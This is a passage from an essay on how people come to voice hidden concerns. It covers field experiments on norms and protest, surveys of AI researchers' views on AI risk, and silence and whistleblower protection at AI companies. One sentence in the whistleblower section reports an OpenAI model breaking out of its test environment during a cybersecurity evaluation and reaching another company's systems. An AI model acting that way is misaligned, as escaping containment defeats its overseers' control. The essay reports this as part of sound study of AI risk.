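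They were also more pessimistic about whether the next generation of men would be less violent. Arias suggests that the broadcast may have made the extent of the violence common knowledge, or led people to expect a backlash against women who objected to it.

Only about a quarter of the invited households went to the cafeteria, but others heard the loudspeaker from home or outside the building. Uninvited people within range also became more likely to see the violence as a problem that the community rejected, but the evidence that they would act differently was weaker. Hearing a public broadcast may therefore be enough to change people's beliefs about a norm, but they may be more likely to act if they also know that their neighbours are gathering to listen.

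This is the most direct field evidence that the same message works better in public, but it comes from one small village. Arias chose at random who received CDs and invitations, but not who lived within range of the loudspeaker. Residents of the two areas were similar on the characteristics he could check, and households near the town hall gave similar results, but the two areas may have differed in ways he couldn't measure. The public version may also have seemed more authoritative, because it came from the town hall as a special event, while the CD came with a request for feedback on a pilot.

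It's also unclear whether private beliefs stayed the same. Invited villagers were somewhat more likely to say that violence against women was common in Quialana. They may have changed their minds, or they may have felt freer to tell an interviewer what they already knew. Only the second explanation fits a pure permission account.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. Hills blocked its signal in some villages but not in others nearby. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) used this variation to estimate how much violence the station caused, comparing reception quality in about 1,000 villages with the number of people later prosecuted for taking part.

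He attributes about 10% of participation in the killing, or 51,000 perpetrators, to the station. Reception of the government-owned Radio Rwanda, whose broadcasts were much less extreme, made no difference, so access to radio in general doesn't seem to explain the result. Militia violence also rose in villages whose neighbours had good reception. The broadcasts accounted for about 6,000 militia members through reception in their own villages and another 16,000 through reception in nearby villages.

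Some of this looks like coordination, because militia violence hardly increased with reception until enough people in a village could receive the station, and then rose sharply. A threshold model would predict this pattern, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish it. The spread to neighbouring villages is also consistent with militias recruiting there in person, which doesn't require common knowledge.

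The study can't separate the effect of the broadcasts' publicity from that of their content, because villages without reception missed both. The broadcasts gave listeners strong reasons to act regardless of what their neighbours had heard. They made it clear that the government would not punish killers, encouraged listeners to believe that Tutsis were about to attack them, and threatened Hutus who refused to take part. Yanagizawa-Drott says that identifying the exact mechanism is beyond the scope of his study.

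Critics have also questioned whether reception is a good measure of exposure. No data exist on who listened to RTLM, and only about a third of households in the areas Yanagizawa-Drott studied owned a radio. People could listen at a neighbour's house, but a map of signal strength doesn't show how often they did. Prosecutions are an imperfect measure of violence too, since courts may have identified more of the perpetrators in some villages than in others. Yanagizawa-Drott checked his results against household survey data on deaths, and again found higher mortality where reception was better.

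Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), responding to an early version of the study, raises another objection by citing Scott Straus's argument that the radio messages mattered only within a wider context of violence. An estimate of the average effect of radio reception during the genocide can't refute this, because every village in the study was in that context. The same broadcasts might have had little effect in a country at peace.

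### Fewer protesters when more will come

Students in Hong Kong became less willing to act when they expected support, although all the experiments so far rest on the assumption that people become more willing. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, surveyed 1,234 students at one university before the annual pro-democracy march on 1 July 2016. About 17% planned to attend. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two thirds of the students this figure, and later asked all of the students whether they had gone.

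| What students had guessed | Attended without hearing the figure | Attended after hearing the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 17% planned to go | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| More than 17% planned to go | 0.9% | 7.3% |

Students became less likely to march when they learned that more of their fellow students planned to go than they had thought, although this result is only marginally significant. They became more likely to march when they learned that fewer planned to go. For these students, marching was a strategic substitute, since it seemed less worthwhile when others took part.

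The result rests on very few marchers, since the percentages imply that only 37 students in the whole sample attended. Among students who had guessed too high, 1 of the 113 who weren't told the figure attended, compared with 18 of the 248 who were. But the most obvious biases would have pushed the result the other way. A high figure should have raised attendance if students had taken it as a sign that the cause was good, or as a hint that the researchers wanted them to march.

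Cantoni and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the students' response. The students may have wanted the march to be big enough to matter, and stayed at home once they expected it to be. They thought a larger march was more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a crackdown. And joining a small march shows more commitment than joining a large one, which appeals to people who want their friends to see that commitment.

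The researchers don't think all protests work this way. Hong Kong's march was part of a long-running movement in a place that still protected basic rights of assembly and speech, so someone who missed one march could join the next. They expect strategic complements to be more likely in a single decisive protest that will either bring down a dictator or end in defeat. Esenaliev and colleagues report that other studies of real activists have found both patterns.

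What people learn about each other also seems to matter. The Saudi men learned that others would approve of their actions, while the Hong Kong students learned that others would act in their place. Telling a worried employee that most of her colleagues share her concern makes speaking up safer. So does telling her that fifty of them have already agreed to sign a letter, but that may also convince her that her signature isn't needed.

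### Support for the three predictions

Field experiments support the permission account's prediction about second-order beliefs better than its other two. Correcting those beliefs, or shifting them with an election result, changed behaviour in Saudi Arabia and Pittsburgh with little sign that people's own views had changed. The main effects in those two places ranged from 8.5 to 15 percentage points, which is substantial for a single piece of information, but most people did what they would have done anyway. The climate and Kyrgyz results show that such corrections can also have very little effect.

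There is less evidence that a message works better in public. Most of it comes from one Mexican village, with weak support from Kyrgyzstan, where publicity mostly made a discouraging message more discouraging. None of these experiments directly tested whether a public warning can move people without telling them anything new. Researchers would have to confirm that everyone in a group had already heard a warning, then repeat it and vary only whether people heard it together.

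Little is known about how long the effects last. The researchers in Pittsburgh measured donations within minutes, and those in Mexico and Kyrgyzstan measured outcomes within days. Only the Saudi experiment followed people for months after correcting their beliefs. The longest follow-up is in *Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2020), which gave randomly chosen Hong Kong students incentives to attend one protest instead of giving them information. Those students were more likely to attend another protest a year later, although their political beliefs hadn't changed.

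## What AI researchers think their colleagues believe

The Saudi husbands had underestimated their neighbours' support for working women by an average of 24 points, so they had something to learn. Telling AI researchers what their colleagues think could have a similar effect only if they also misjudge each other's views, and few people have checked whether they do.

The main early evidence is the NLP Community Metasurvey, reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022). It surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of the 480 people who completed it, the analysis covered the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. These 327 were about 5% of everyone who met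 that condition.

Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement, then chose one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, to predict what percentage of the target group would agree.

### A disagreement that people knew about

Four statements concerned AGI and very large effects of AI. The percentages leave out the few people who didn't take a side.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% |
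| Recent large-scale machine learning is a significant step towards AGI | 57% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% |
| Decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war | 36% |

On the first two statements, researchers' predictions split much as the answers did, with no marked error in either direction. Michael and colleagues conclude that AGI was controversial and that researchers knew it was. These results don't fit pluralistic ignorance, because the majority who thought AGI should be a priority don't seem to have believed that they were a small minority.

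For the other two statements, the paper's commentary covers only respondents' own views. It does mention that only two issues in the survey were noticeably more controversial than respondents had expected, and neither was about AGI or catastrophe. If researchers had predicted that 10% of their colleagues would find a catastrophe plausible, the true figure of 36% should have made that statement a third such issue. I wouldn't rely on this too heavily, because the paper's count misses a statement about explainable AI that seems to qualify, but it makes a very large underestimate of concern unlikely.

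It's hard to say how much concern the 36% represents. Some respondents objected that "all-out nuclear war" was too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder wording, so Michael and colleagues think the figure understates serious concern. The figure could also overstate it. In the comments on *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a summary by one of the organisers, a reader pointed out that "plausible" might mean a chance of 1% or more to one person and "not completely impossible" to another. The organiser replied that people who tested early versions had pushed for wordings that seemed open to debate.

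Another reader of that summary had underestimated NLP researchers' concern, expecting fewer of them to take AGI seriously or to consider it potentially catastrophic. But this reader was apparently outside the field, and outsiders tend to make bigger mistakes.

### Guesses towards the middle

Respondents were much less accurate about other subjects. Their biggest error was about scaling, the idea that existing techniques with enough computing power and data would solve practically any important problem in NLP. Only 17% agreed, but respondents predicted on average that 47% would.

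The last column of this table shows how far the average guess would have to move from the true figure towards 50% to produce each error, as a test for guessing towards the middle.

| Statement | Agreed | Predicted | Movement towards 50% needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling will solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% | 91% of the way |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring fields | 82% | 53% | 91% |
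| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and accuracy | 25% | 47% | 88% |
| Text-only tests can measure language understanding | 36% | 47% | 79% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% | Beyond 50% |
| Most research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% | Can't explain it |

Guessing could explain the scaling error, but only if respondents had almost no idea what their colleagues thought. Their predictions varied widely, as we would expect if many were unsure.

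It can't explain the last row, because half the field held that view and the average prediction was still 14 points too low. The same is true of two more statements. Half of respondents thought that some important problems would require explicit knowledge of linguistic structure, and 51% thought they would require strong assumptions designed by experts. The predictions for both were 12 to 19 points too low.

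These researchers overestimated their colleagues' enthusiasm for large models and underestimated criticism of the field's direction. Michael et al. suspect that some voices are over-represented in public discussion, much as Miller would expect in a large group.

The reassuring result on AGI is also weaker because researchers may have been guessing. Someone who guessed 50% for every statement would have been off by only seven or eight points on the first two AGI statements, so researchers could have looked well informed about their colleagues without knowing much about them. The catastrophe statement is the most useful of the four because only 36% agreed with it. Guesses near 50% would overestimate concern, so a clear underestimate would be good evidence that researchers had misread each other.

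Small errors in the average predictions mean little because Michael and colleagues counted each range as its midpoint. If every respondent had correctly chosen 40–60% for the statement that 58% agreed with, the average prediction would have been 50%, an eight-point underestimate.

A biased sample can also create an apparent error in researchers' predictions. Thirty-seven percent of respondents found the survey through Twitter, 73% worked in academia, and Americans were heavily over-represented. Suppose 45% of the whole field thinks AGI should be a priority and researchers predict 50%. If survey volunteers are keener on the subject and 58% of them think so, researchers will seem to underestimate support when they have slightly overestimated it.

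The 5% of respondents who were completely confident in their predictions had the largest average error, 20.9 points, compared with 18.5 for those who were slightly confident. This looks more like pluralistic ignorance than guessing, though few of the differences between confidence groups were statistically significant.

### Predictions within the AI safety community

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, surveyed people concerned with long-term AI risk in 2021 and wrote down his own predictions first. Comparing his predictions with the answers tests only one person's picture of the community, so it is weak evidence of how well its members know each other's views. The risk estimates he received were higher than those in some comparable surveys. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, he guessed that several small effects, including chance, caused this. He suggested that people who give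 estimates publicly or under their own names may be those with lower estimates. If so, public estimates understate the community's concern. He also suggested that knowing the survey came from him could have pushed respondents' answers up.

In a 2024 survey, AE Studio, a technology company, asked alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, to predict their community's views as well as give their own. These researchers had already chosen to work on the danger, so surveying them can reveal misunderstandings about which research is worth doing or how optimistic colleagues are, but it can't show whether other AI researchers are hiding their concern.

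### How one researcher can look both calm and worried

Most surveys of AI researchers measure only the researchers' own beliefs, and their results seem to contradict each other. Much of the contradiction disappears if we imagine one researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction but spends more time worrying about disinformation.

In 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's own account, answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not", because few respondents named existential risk. But the survey question measured only each respondent's biggest worry. A researcher who answered "disinformation" could still have been seriously worried about existential risk.

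*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports predictions collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Half of respondents put the chance of human extinction, or of similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5% or more. Our researcher would be in that half, so she would look worried in this survey and unconcerned in the UCL survey, even though she held the same view in both.

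She would probably also have agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks", as 78% of respondents did in a 2025 survey of AI experts. Agreeing commits her to very little, because the statement is about what researchers ought to care about, not how likely a catastrophe is or what she would give up to prevent one. For the permission account, though, this may be the most relevant of the three results. If about four in five experts think concern is appropriate, a researcher who voices it is unlikely to meet general disapproval, but this can reassure her only if she knows that they think so.

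Wording can also affect who answers. Grace and colleagues invited about 20,000 researchers, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the perspective of people who fear AI will destroy humanity. About 14% of those invited took part. The share of all invitees who put the risk at 5% or more could therefore range from about 7%, if no nonrespondents held that view, to about 93%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is credible, and Grace and colleagues took steps to limit and check for bias, but they couldn't observe nonrespondents' opinions.

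Some researchers choose survey participants for their interest in risk. In 2026, a team from the University of Queensland and MIT surveyed 272 specialists, described in the university's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) as international AI risk experts. MIT Sloan reports that these experts estimated catastrophic risks to be far above the levels that safety standards usually tolerate. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants normally see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. This shows participants what their colleagues think, but it also makes their final answers less independent.

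Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that the UCL team surveyed its 4,260 researchers before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers may well have become more worried since then. We can't tell by comparing the UCL survey with a later one that asked different people different questions. Measuring any change would require asking the same questions again.

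*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, meaning work on the most advanced systems. That is a stronger position than calling a catastrophe plausible. But "slowing or stopping" combines two different policies, and the result depends on who answered and on the assumptions in the question. Our researcher might support a slowdown that applied to every company and oppose one that applied only to her own. She might also want a slowdown because of disinformation. The result suggests that support for restraint is widespread, but it doesn't show how much of that support comes from fear of extinction, or whether supporters know how many others agree.

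### Hidden concern or open disagreement?

The evidence favours open disagreement as the main explanation, at least among academics working on language in 2022. Researchers disagreed about AGI and expected each other to disagree. Their priorities largely followed their beliefs about the technology. Of those who thought AGI should be a priority, 74% thought recent work was a significant step towards it, compared with 37% of the rest.

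Experts also disagree about how a danger would develop. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely. They disagreed about whether it would kill a tenth of the world's population, partly because some expected warning events to lead to protective rules first. Those forecasters in effect expect the alarm that Yudkowsky says won't come. Telling them that their colleagues are worried wouldn't settle whether they are right to expect it.

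Some researchers are probably calm because they are unfamiliar with the arguments. In the 2025 survey that produced the 78% figure, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts knew the least about such ideas. This fits the evidence account better than the permission account, although people who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject.

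The metasurvey doesn't rule out some misreading, however. Forty-one percent of respondents thought governments should regulate NLP systems, and the average prediction was accurate. Yet 31% of respondents predicted that no more than 20% would agree. Any of them who supported regulation would have felt much more isolated than they were. The average can be accurate even with many such people if others overestimate support, and the permission account requires only enough of them to start a cascade.

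Researchers could also misjudge how worried their colleagues are even if they know roughly who takes AGI seriously. Among respondents who expected NLP to do good overall in the future, 32% also thought an AI catastrophe was plausible. A colleague who hears one of them praise the field's benefits may not guess that they hold this second view. In a September 2026 post quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that many senior researchers soften in public what they say in private. Most respondents to the 2022 survey were academics, so it couldn't have found much of this softening.

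I would therefore expect open disagreement across the field and hidden concern in parts of it, perhaps more about what to do than about whether there is a danger. This is a guess, because only two surveys of AI researchers, the metasurvey and AE Studio's, seem to have asked respondents to predict a wide range of their colleagues' views, and only the metasurvey covered people outside AI safety. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked AI researchers how worried they think their colleagues are.

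The closest thing to a measure of what AI researchers think their colleagues believe is a 2025 question to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts. It asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%. These answers are second-order beliefs, but they are about progress, and about what people will think years from now. The institute at first presented the 23% as the chance of rapid progress, then corrected its report after *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out the error. The two figures can differ widely, since a panelist could be certain that progress will be rapid and still expect only 23% of her colleagues to say so.

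A better survey would have the same researchers report their own concern and estimate their colleagues', let them give exact percentages, and include some views that about half of them hold. It would also cover actions, such as supporting a slowdown if all the leading companies joined in. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a survey of American and Chinese experts on the risks and how to deal with them. The paper predicts mostly contradictory answers for now but suggests that the survey could uncover unexpected agreement across borders. Having each country's experts also predict the other's answers would show whether they underestimate concern there, which could matter a great deal if each side is racing because it assumes the other isn't worried.

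Correcting that mistake might not be enough to slow anyone down. The same paper describes a discussion at the 2026 World Economic Forum in which the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they favoured slower development. Each heard the other say it, but they still doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

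## Silence inside AI companies

People who work at AI companies have reasons to keep quiet that most academics don't, because their shares, promotions and access to information depend on their employer. Two older theories describe how silence spreads through a group. In one, people mainly fear their bosses, and in the other they fear being alone among their peers.

### Bosses and peers

In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) tried to explain why whole workforces withhold information about problems. In their account, the silence starts with managers who feel threatened by bad news, or who assume that staff are self-interested and that agreement is a sign of health. These managers rarely ask for criticism and react badly when they get it. Their staff talk to each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous, useless or both.

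Employees can exaggerate the risk of speaking up. Morrison and Milliken's *Sounds of Silence* gives the example of an employee who voices dissent and soon afterwards misses a promotion. Some colleagues assume that the dissent was the reason, the story spreads, and before long everyone believes that the company punishes critics. Managers may take the resulting silence for agreement.

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 people from consulting, finance, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four of them had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Twelve feared a label such as "troublemaker", eleven feared damaging relationships they relied on, ten thought that speaking would change nothing, and nine feared punishment such as losing their job or a promotion. (Many gave more than one reason.)

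Of the 34, 26 said that their colleagues also knew about the problem and were just as uneasy about raising it. This doesn't look like pluralistic ignorance. These people thought their colleagues agreed with them, often because the colleagues had said so in private, and they still said nothing to the boss. The sample was a small group of part-time business students who had volunteered, and nobody checked what the colleagues really thought. But the study shows that people can be unsure how a manager will react even when they think they know their colleagues' views, and a survey of those views wouldn't remove that doubt.

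The second theory, the spiral of silence, doesn't require a boss. The German opinion researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed it in 1974. In this theory, people fear being isolated even if they are right, whereas in reputational herding they fear being wrong alone. They therefore keep track of which opinions seem to be gaining ground. Those who think their own view is losing ground stop voicing it, which makes it seem rarer, and then more of the people who hold it go quiet.

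*The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018), a meta-analysis of 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants, found a small average correlation (0.10) between how much support people thought their political opinion had and how willing they were to express it. The correlation was no weaker online. It was largest, at 0.34, when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues that affected them directly.

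Suppose that 60 of a company's 100 researchers are worried about AI and 40 are calm, but all of them believe that most are calm. With a correlation of 0.10, roughly 45% of the worried researchers and 55% of the calm ones speak. A listener would hear 27 worried voices and 22 calm ones, so the worried would still be a majority, at 55%. With a correlation of 0.34, about 33% of the worried researchers and 67% of the calm ones speak. The listener would then hear about 20 worried voices and 27 calm ones, and conclude that most people are calm.

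So an effect of average size would make a majority look smaller, but only the larger effect could hide it. Colleagues discussing the technology they build probably show something closer to the larger effect, since they know each other and the issue affects their work. But these studies measured political talk among ordinary citizens, and a correlation can also arise because outspoken people hear more agreement.

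A small effect could also build up over time. Matthes points out in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence* that few studies have followed people long enough to see whether it does. His own survey, which asked people about unemployment three times, supported the theory. The theory also allows for people who express their opinions whatever the climate of opinion. Matthes, Rios Morrison and Schemer (2010) call them "hardcore" individuals in *A Spiral of Silence for Some*.

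### What speaking has cost

In 2024, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in vested OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down that year after the press reported on the terms.

Outsiders hear nothing from former employees who have signed an agreement like this, and may assume that they left without complaints. Current staff can make the same mistake about colleagues who have gone. But in March 2024, before the terms became news, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report which found that workers at some of the leading AI companies had significant worries about the safety of their work.

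In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and most of what worried the signatories wasn't illegal.

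Money may have been the main obstacle, since the letter came soon after OpenAI dropped its terms. But potential signatories had also seen from the press attention that the public would listen and that a company could lose a fight with a former employee. Only thirteen people signed, which is a small number for two large companies.

A dispute from January 2026 shows how fear can persist after a contract ends. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody can prove whether the firing was retaliation. The case closely resembles Morrison and Milliken's example of the missed promotion, because her former colleagues may become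 more cautious whether or not the company was punishing her for objecting.

Some of the deterrents to speaking up are purely social. "Doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, according to an interview that Qureshi summarises. Fear of that label resembles the fear of being called a troublemaker, the most common fear in the 2003 interviews, and changing a contract would not remove it.

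### What the law protects

No single US law covers all whistleblowers. A federal statute protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. Private-sector workers generally have protection only for reporting particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of illegal acts.

Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, it is unclear whether the law would have protected them.

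California went further in 2025 with SB 53, which protects employees of AI developers who disclose a catastrophic risk. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A flaw expected to injure 30 people and cause $200 million in damage would fall below it.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would apply the "substantial and specific" danger standard to AI employees nationwide, so the same person might well be protected. It would cover reports made inside or outside the company and stop employers from forcing disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, with contractors included, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions. All three were still proposals in August 2026.

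Congress could also weaken California's law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The wording of such a measure would determine whether it affected SB 53's whistleblower protection.

Even the strongest of these bills would protect only some kinds of speech. An employee who says publicly that the whole industry should stop is giving an opinion about policy, and probably couldn't rely on the same protection as one who reports a specific danger, such as that a particular model can escape its test environment.

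### Should insiders say they want a halt?

Bagiński and Buteau (2025), in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, started a long argument on the forum LessWrong about that second kind of speech. They addressed researchers who join AI companies to make them safer, but who think the race to build AGI is unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban. They asked these researchers to say so publicly and to press their employers to allow it. They also asked everyone else to praise those who spoke and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who joined and kept quiet.

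Bagiński and Buteau think a lack of common knowledge is a large part of the obstacle. They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, but each can catch a rabbit alone. If nobody says they would prefer the stag, everyone goes on hunting rabbits. A researcher doesn't have to resign or stop competing to say it. She can say that she will help her company win as long as the race continues, but that she wishes all the companies would stop.

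Buteau described private conversations with friends at AI companies who shared his view but wouldn't voice it. He told them that calling for a rule that would bind every company is more loyal than asking their own company to slow down alone. They accepted the argument but still expected their colleagues to react badly, and some worried about losing their jobs.

In the comments, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, added that silence misleads politicians. He said several elected officials had told him they doubted the danger because the companies talk about risk but never ask anyone to stop them. He thought even a dozen respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say. Leahy and Gabe had earlier made a harsher version of the argument, saying that hiding one's beliefs in ways that predictably mislead people is lying.

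The most detailed reply came from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The podcast host Robert Wiblin describes him as a founder of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. Nanda disagreed with the aim. He thought a ban was politically unrealistic and likely to be badly implemented, and he didn't think AI safety was so hard that every other plan was doomed. He asked readers to consider that a silent researcher might simply disagree with them.

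He also doubted that more openness would change much. Famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton were already giving warnings. If half of all the safety staff at AI companies called for a halt, the other half would say something different, and politicians would still see experts disagreeing. Nanda said he would be shocked if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, could be persuaded to call for one. (He wrote this before the staff letter of 2026.)

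At a large company, employees get permission to speak to journalists only if the company trusts them not to cause damaging headlines, and press offices often insist on approving podcasts before release. Somebody who used an interview to condemn the industry would probably lose that permission, and might lose their job if they kept giving interviews without it. Nanda worried more that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them. He thought a memo or a frank comment in a company-wide chat would do more to change a company's culture, at less risk.

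Nanda conceded that listeners could draw the wrong conclusions if they assumed he was saying everything he thought on a podcast. He thought audiences should know that company employees hold things back. But an audience that knows this still can't tell whether a particular speaker is hiding alarm or isn't alarmed. Soares replied that researchers should consider leaving a company that barred them from podcasts for saying in passing that a halt would be better.

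A commenter who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind agreed with Soares, based on his own experience. He had been afraid to speak publicly, though he often couldn't name anything specific that he had reason to fear. Even during a period when he hardly minded whether he stayed at OpenAI, he was scared of doing anything that might get him fired. This is the exaggerated fear that Morrison and Milliken describe. He also argued that years of quiet influence in Washington had counted for little once ChatGPT changed the debate. Another commenter replied that this example supports the opposite conclusion, because a public demonstration of what AI could do had changed people's minds, not a few brave people speaking out. ChatGPT was both new evidence and a public event, so the example doesn't settle the matter.

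Both sides made assumptions about how many insiders want a halt, and nobody had good figures. Openness would strengthen the case for a halt if most insiders want one, but if only a fifth do, it would mainly show politicians that four fifths don't. The proposal to treat people who keep quiet with suspicion could also distort what insiders say. One commenter warned that once speaking out became the norm, peer pressure would push people into statements stronger than their real views. That would replace one kind of preference falsification with another, and politicians would learn less from each statement.

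*Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, a follow-up post by the same authors, suggests that employers only partly explain the silence. The authors had circulated a short statement to safety researchers, most of them outside the leading companies. Some agreed that a ban would be desirable but declined to sign. They objected to ambiguous words, to the lack of a way to lift the ban, or to giving opinions on policy when their expertise was technical. Others wanted to save their political influence for later or didn't want the attention. A commenter thought the authors should have asked researchers what they would sign before drafting anything.

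The post proposes conditional commitments for people who don't want to sign alone. Suppose 20 researchers would each sign if at least ten others did. If they have to sign one at a time in public, nobody goes first. If each instead privately promises an organiser to sign on that condition, the organiser can see that all the conditions are met and publish the 20 names at once. This addresses the fear of signing alone, but not objections to the wording or to a ban itself.

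### Eighty-two percent

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity. In the same survey, 72% said they would support a pause on AI capabilities.

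These figures are weak evidence. They come from Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, which benefits when a striking number gets into the news. An "AI worker" could be someone who trains the most advanced models or someone who sells a customer-service chatbot. People with a grievance are also more likely to answer a survey about silence. If only half of all AI workers had ever kept quiet, but they were four and a half times as likely as the rest to take part, 82% of respondents would still have reported keeping quiet.

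The question was also broader than the headlines implied. It covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so it counts an engineer who didn't mention that a sales demonstration exaggerated what the product could do. It also counts someone who has raised dozens of concerns and held back once.

Even if the 82% is accurate, it may not be unusually high. In the 2003 interviews, 85% of interviewees from ordinary businesses had felt unable to raise a concern. The two questions differ and neither sample is representative, but the comparison gives no reason to think that AI companies are worse than other employers.

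### Reasons for saying nothing in public

An employee who never comments publicly on the dangers of AI could have any of several reasons, and they call for different responses.

| Reason for public silence | What she probably does inside the company | What might lead her to speak publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment or a bad reputation | Says little there either, or confides only in friends | Legal protection, or enough others speaking first |
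| Loyalty to colleagues or the company | Raises concerns with the people responsible | A statement that doesn't single out her employer |
| Belief that private influence works better | Argues her case to senior managers | Evidence that managers ignore her, or that public pressure works |
| Belief that speaking is useless | Has stopped raising concerns | An example of a warning that changed a decision |
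| Worry about AI, but opposition to a halt | Discusses the danger openly | A statement about the danger that doesn't call for a halt |
| Lack of concern | Has nothing to raise | New evidence of danger |

Silence out of loyalty is easy to mistake for fear. Eight of the 40 people in the 2003 interviews had kept quiet partly to protect somebody else, such as a boss they liked or a predecessor who was about to retire. A researcher may also stay quiet because she believes she has more influence in private, but that belief is harder to check because it is also a comfortable excuse. Bagiński and Buteau worry that people who join a company to change it gradually adapt to it, and end up staying only because somebody worse might replace them. One possible check is whether the researcher can name a decision she changed, or say in advance what would persuade her that the private approach had failed.

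Some staff are probably silent because they aren't concerned, too, given how few researchers in the UCL survey named existential risk as their biggest worry. Staff can also be concerned and still oppose a halt. One OpenAI employee in the LessWrong discussion said dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity, but thought the chance of it killing or disempowering everyone in the next few decades was tiny. The employee opposed a pause because it would deprive people of AI's benefits.

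An Anthropic employee in the same discussion doesn't fit any row of the table. They work on making AI more capable, regularly tell colleagues that the world is being reckless, and haven't found that this hurts them socially. They think a worldwide moratorium of a few decades would be much better than the present course, although they would probably prefer to slow development five- to tenfold and keep the option of pausing it. They wrote that they would probably quit if they thought a large share of people at other companies felt the same way, but they don't believe enough of them do. Their decision to stay depends on a possibly mistaken guess about people at rival companies, rather than on doubt about the danger or fear of speaking.

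## July to November 2026: warnings from AI company staff as a test case

On 28 July 2026, a total of 1,134 employees of rival AI companies publicly warned in *Pacing the Frontier* that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" development. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

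Six weeks later, a researcher's resignation post reached a far larger audience than similar posts before it. Together, the two events are a rough test of the permission account on AI company staff, though neither was an experiment.

### A letter that employers approved of

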